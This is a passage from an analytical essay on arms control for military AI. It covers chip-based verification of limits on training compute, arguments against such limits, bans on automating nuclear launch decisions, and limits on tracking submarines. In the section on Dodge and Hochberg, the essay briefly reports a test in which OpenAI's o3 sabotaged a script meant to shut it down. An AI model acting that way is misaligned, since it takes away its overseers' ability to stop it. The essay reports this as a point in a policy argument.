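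The owner has to keep records of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at several stages. Inspectors choose some chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the owner which run produced each fingerprint. To check the answer, they repeat short stretches of the training and see whether they get the recorded result. They would do this on computers that both sides trust, so that the inspectors could not steal the model.

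Random checks work well against a large violation. If a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, each chip an inspector reads at random has a 1 per cent chance of coming from that run. The chance of missing the run after reading n chips is 0.99ⁿ, so reading 230 gives a 90 per cent chance of catching it, provided the chips stored its fingerprint. If the run used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to read about 2,300 for the same chance. But a run at the limit would take nearly eight years on 1,000 chips, and the model would be far out of date by the time it was finished.

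The scheme fails if enough chips are never registered. With 50,000 smuggled or secretly made chips, a country could finish the same run in 58 days, and sampling registered chips would not reveal it. Many chips already in use would need new software or replacement. Both governments would also have to let inspectors into military computing sites, or accept that the other side's sites might hide a violation.

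The limit would soon need changing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that pace, if training a model takes 10²⁶ operations today, training one that performs as well would take an eighth as many in two years. Developers now also improve models by having them attempt millions of tasks and reinforcing the successful attempts. Much of that work looks like ordinary use and can be spread over several sites, which makes it harder to recognize as one training run.

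Most military software is far below any plausible limit. A program that recognizes vehicles in drone video might take 10²⁰ operations to train, a millionth of the limit, and a single server with eight chips could train it in about nine hours. The scheme also wouldn't affect systems already deployed or open-weight models that an army has already downloaded.

Monitoring computing power would therefore do very little to limit drones or targeting software. It is much better suited to easing the fear that a rival is secretly close to superintelligence, because that fear concerns the largest training runs. A government that knew roughly how much computing power its rival was using would still have to guess what the rival's models could do, but would have less reason to assume the worst and attack.

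### The case against limits

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject this whole approach, calling it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and that inspecting the model would not show which it had been used for. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their article containing this argument.

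Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors cannot tell a civilian model from a military one by examining it. Their claim that computing time and the other inputs to AI cannot be inspected or capped either is less convincing, because they propose instead to deny China advanced chips, including "the chips already in the wild". A government that can track chips well enough to do that has already built much of the register that Shavit's scheme requires. Export controls have the advantage of not needing China's consent, but Dodge and Hochberg concede that the controls leak badly. In Singapore, for instance, prosecutors charged three men with lying about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going.

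Their other main argument is that limits would help China because it is behind. American courts would hold American companies to an agreement, while the Communist Party would protect Chinese companies that broke it. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this worry about cheating is reasonable. But limits only sometimes help the side that is behind. The Soviet Union refused a nuclear freeze in 1964 because it was behind.

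Whether an agreement to limit AI would favor the United States or China depends on what it limits. If both agreed not to build models better than today's best American ones, China would catch up within months. If they froze their stocks of chips instead, the United States would keep its large lead in computing power. China would presumably welcome the first agreement and refuse the second, and the United States would do the reverse. This is the usual difficulty of negotiating without parity, and it makes a general limit on AI very unlikely for now.

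Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States should move "as quickly as possible" and keep its lead. That advice depends on the lead lasting. They cite estimates that control over key technologies such as chipmaking tools will remain valuable for five to ten years, but the lead in models is only months. They also describe a test in which OpenAI's o3, in 79 of 100 runs, sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, and they conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important". If so, the United States and China share at least one interest, whichever country is ahead.

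### Limits on nuclear launch decisions

A ban on letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons avoids most of these objections. Neither country has to give up a lead in chips or models or slow its civilian industry. Each also has a reason of its own to obey, since a false alarm in an automated system could destroy the country that built it.

A commitment not to automate nuclear launch decisions could not be verified by inspection. No government will show a rival the software in its nuclear command posts, and if it did, it could change the software afterwards. But cheating would bring little advantage. A country that secretly automated its launch decisions would save a few minutes if it ever had to retaliate, but it would not be able to destroy any more of its enemy's weapons.

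The Soviet Union kept its Dead Hand system secret, even though an automated system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Officers in a bunker would still have made the final decision, but the case shows that a government afraid of losing its leaders may automate part of its response without telling anyone. The promise is therefore most likely to hold if each side also believes its command system would survive an attack.

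The two countries could make the Lima statement stricter without inspectors. They could promise, for example, that officers would check any warning generated by software against a second kind of sensor before it reached a president. They could also promise not to hack each other's nuclear command networks. That promise would be harder to keep, because spies have good reasons to enter those networks and the victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack.

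### Is there a MIRV of military AI?

In early 1970 the United States had tested MIRVs but not deployed them, so a verifiable ban was still possible. The United States also had a strong reason to want a ban, because MIRVs would later endanger its own silos. The table compares four uses of AI with that situation.

| Capability | In use already? | Could a rival watch tests? | Danger to the United States if a rival had it |
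|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that choose targets | Yes, in Ukraine | Partly | High for bases and ships |
| AI hacking of nuclear command systems | Not publicly known | Hardly at all | High |
| Tracking truck-mounted missiles | In development | Satellites and drones, but not software | Low for its nuclear forces |
| Tracking submarines across an ocean | No known system | Sensors at sea, but not software | Very high |

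Autonomous drones are past the stage when a ban could be verified. AI hacking looks similar in one respect, because the United States has a short lead and its rivals will probably catch up. But engineers can test an AI hacker inside a data centre, where radar and satellites can't detect the test, so a ban on AI hacking may never be verifiable.

Tracking truck-mounted missiles would threaten China's ability to retaliate, much as MIRVs threatened missiles in silos. The United States has no intercontinental missiles on trucks, so its nuclear forces would be little worse off if China copied the tracking technology. Washington therefore has less reason to give it up than it had to give up MIRVs.

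A limit on submarine tracking comes closest to being both useful to the United States and possible to check. The United States keeps more than half of its deployed nuclear warheads on submarines, so it would lose a great deal if both sides could find each other's submarines across whole oceans. Tracking them on that scale would also take tens of thousands of drones or other sensors, which would be hard to build and deploy in secret. The two countries could, for instance, agree to keep large numbers of underwater drones out of each other's submarine patrol areas.

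The comparison is imperfect because MIRVs worked in 1970, while nobody has shown that AI can make the oceans transparent. Even if that proves impossible, a ban would immediately put the United States at a disadvantage. Its navy would have to limit its pursuit of China's noisy submarines, where it already has an advantage, to protect its own submarines from a Chinese system that does not yet exist.
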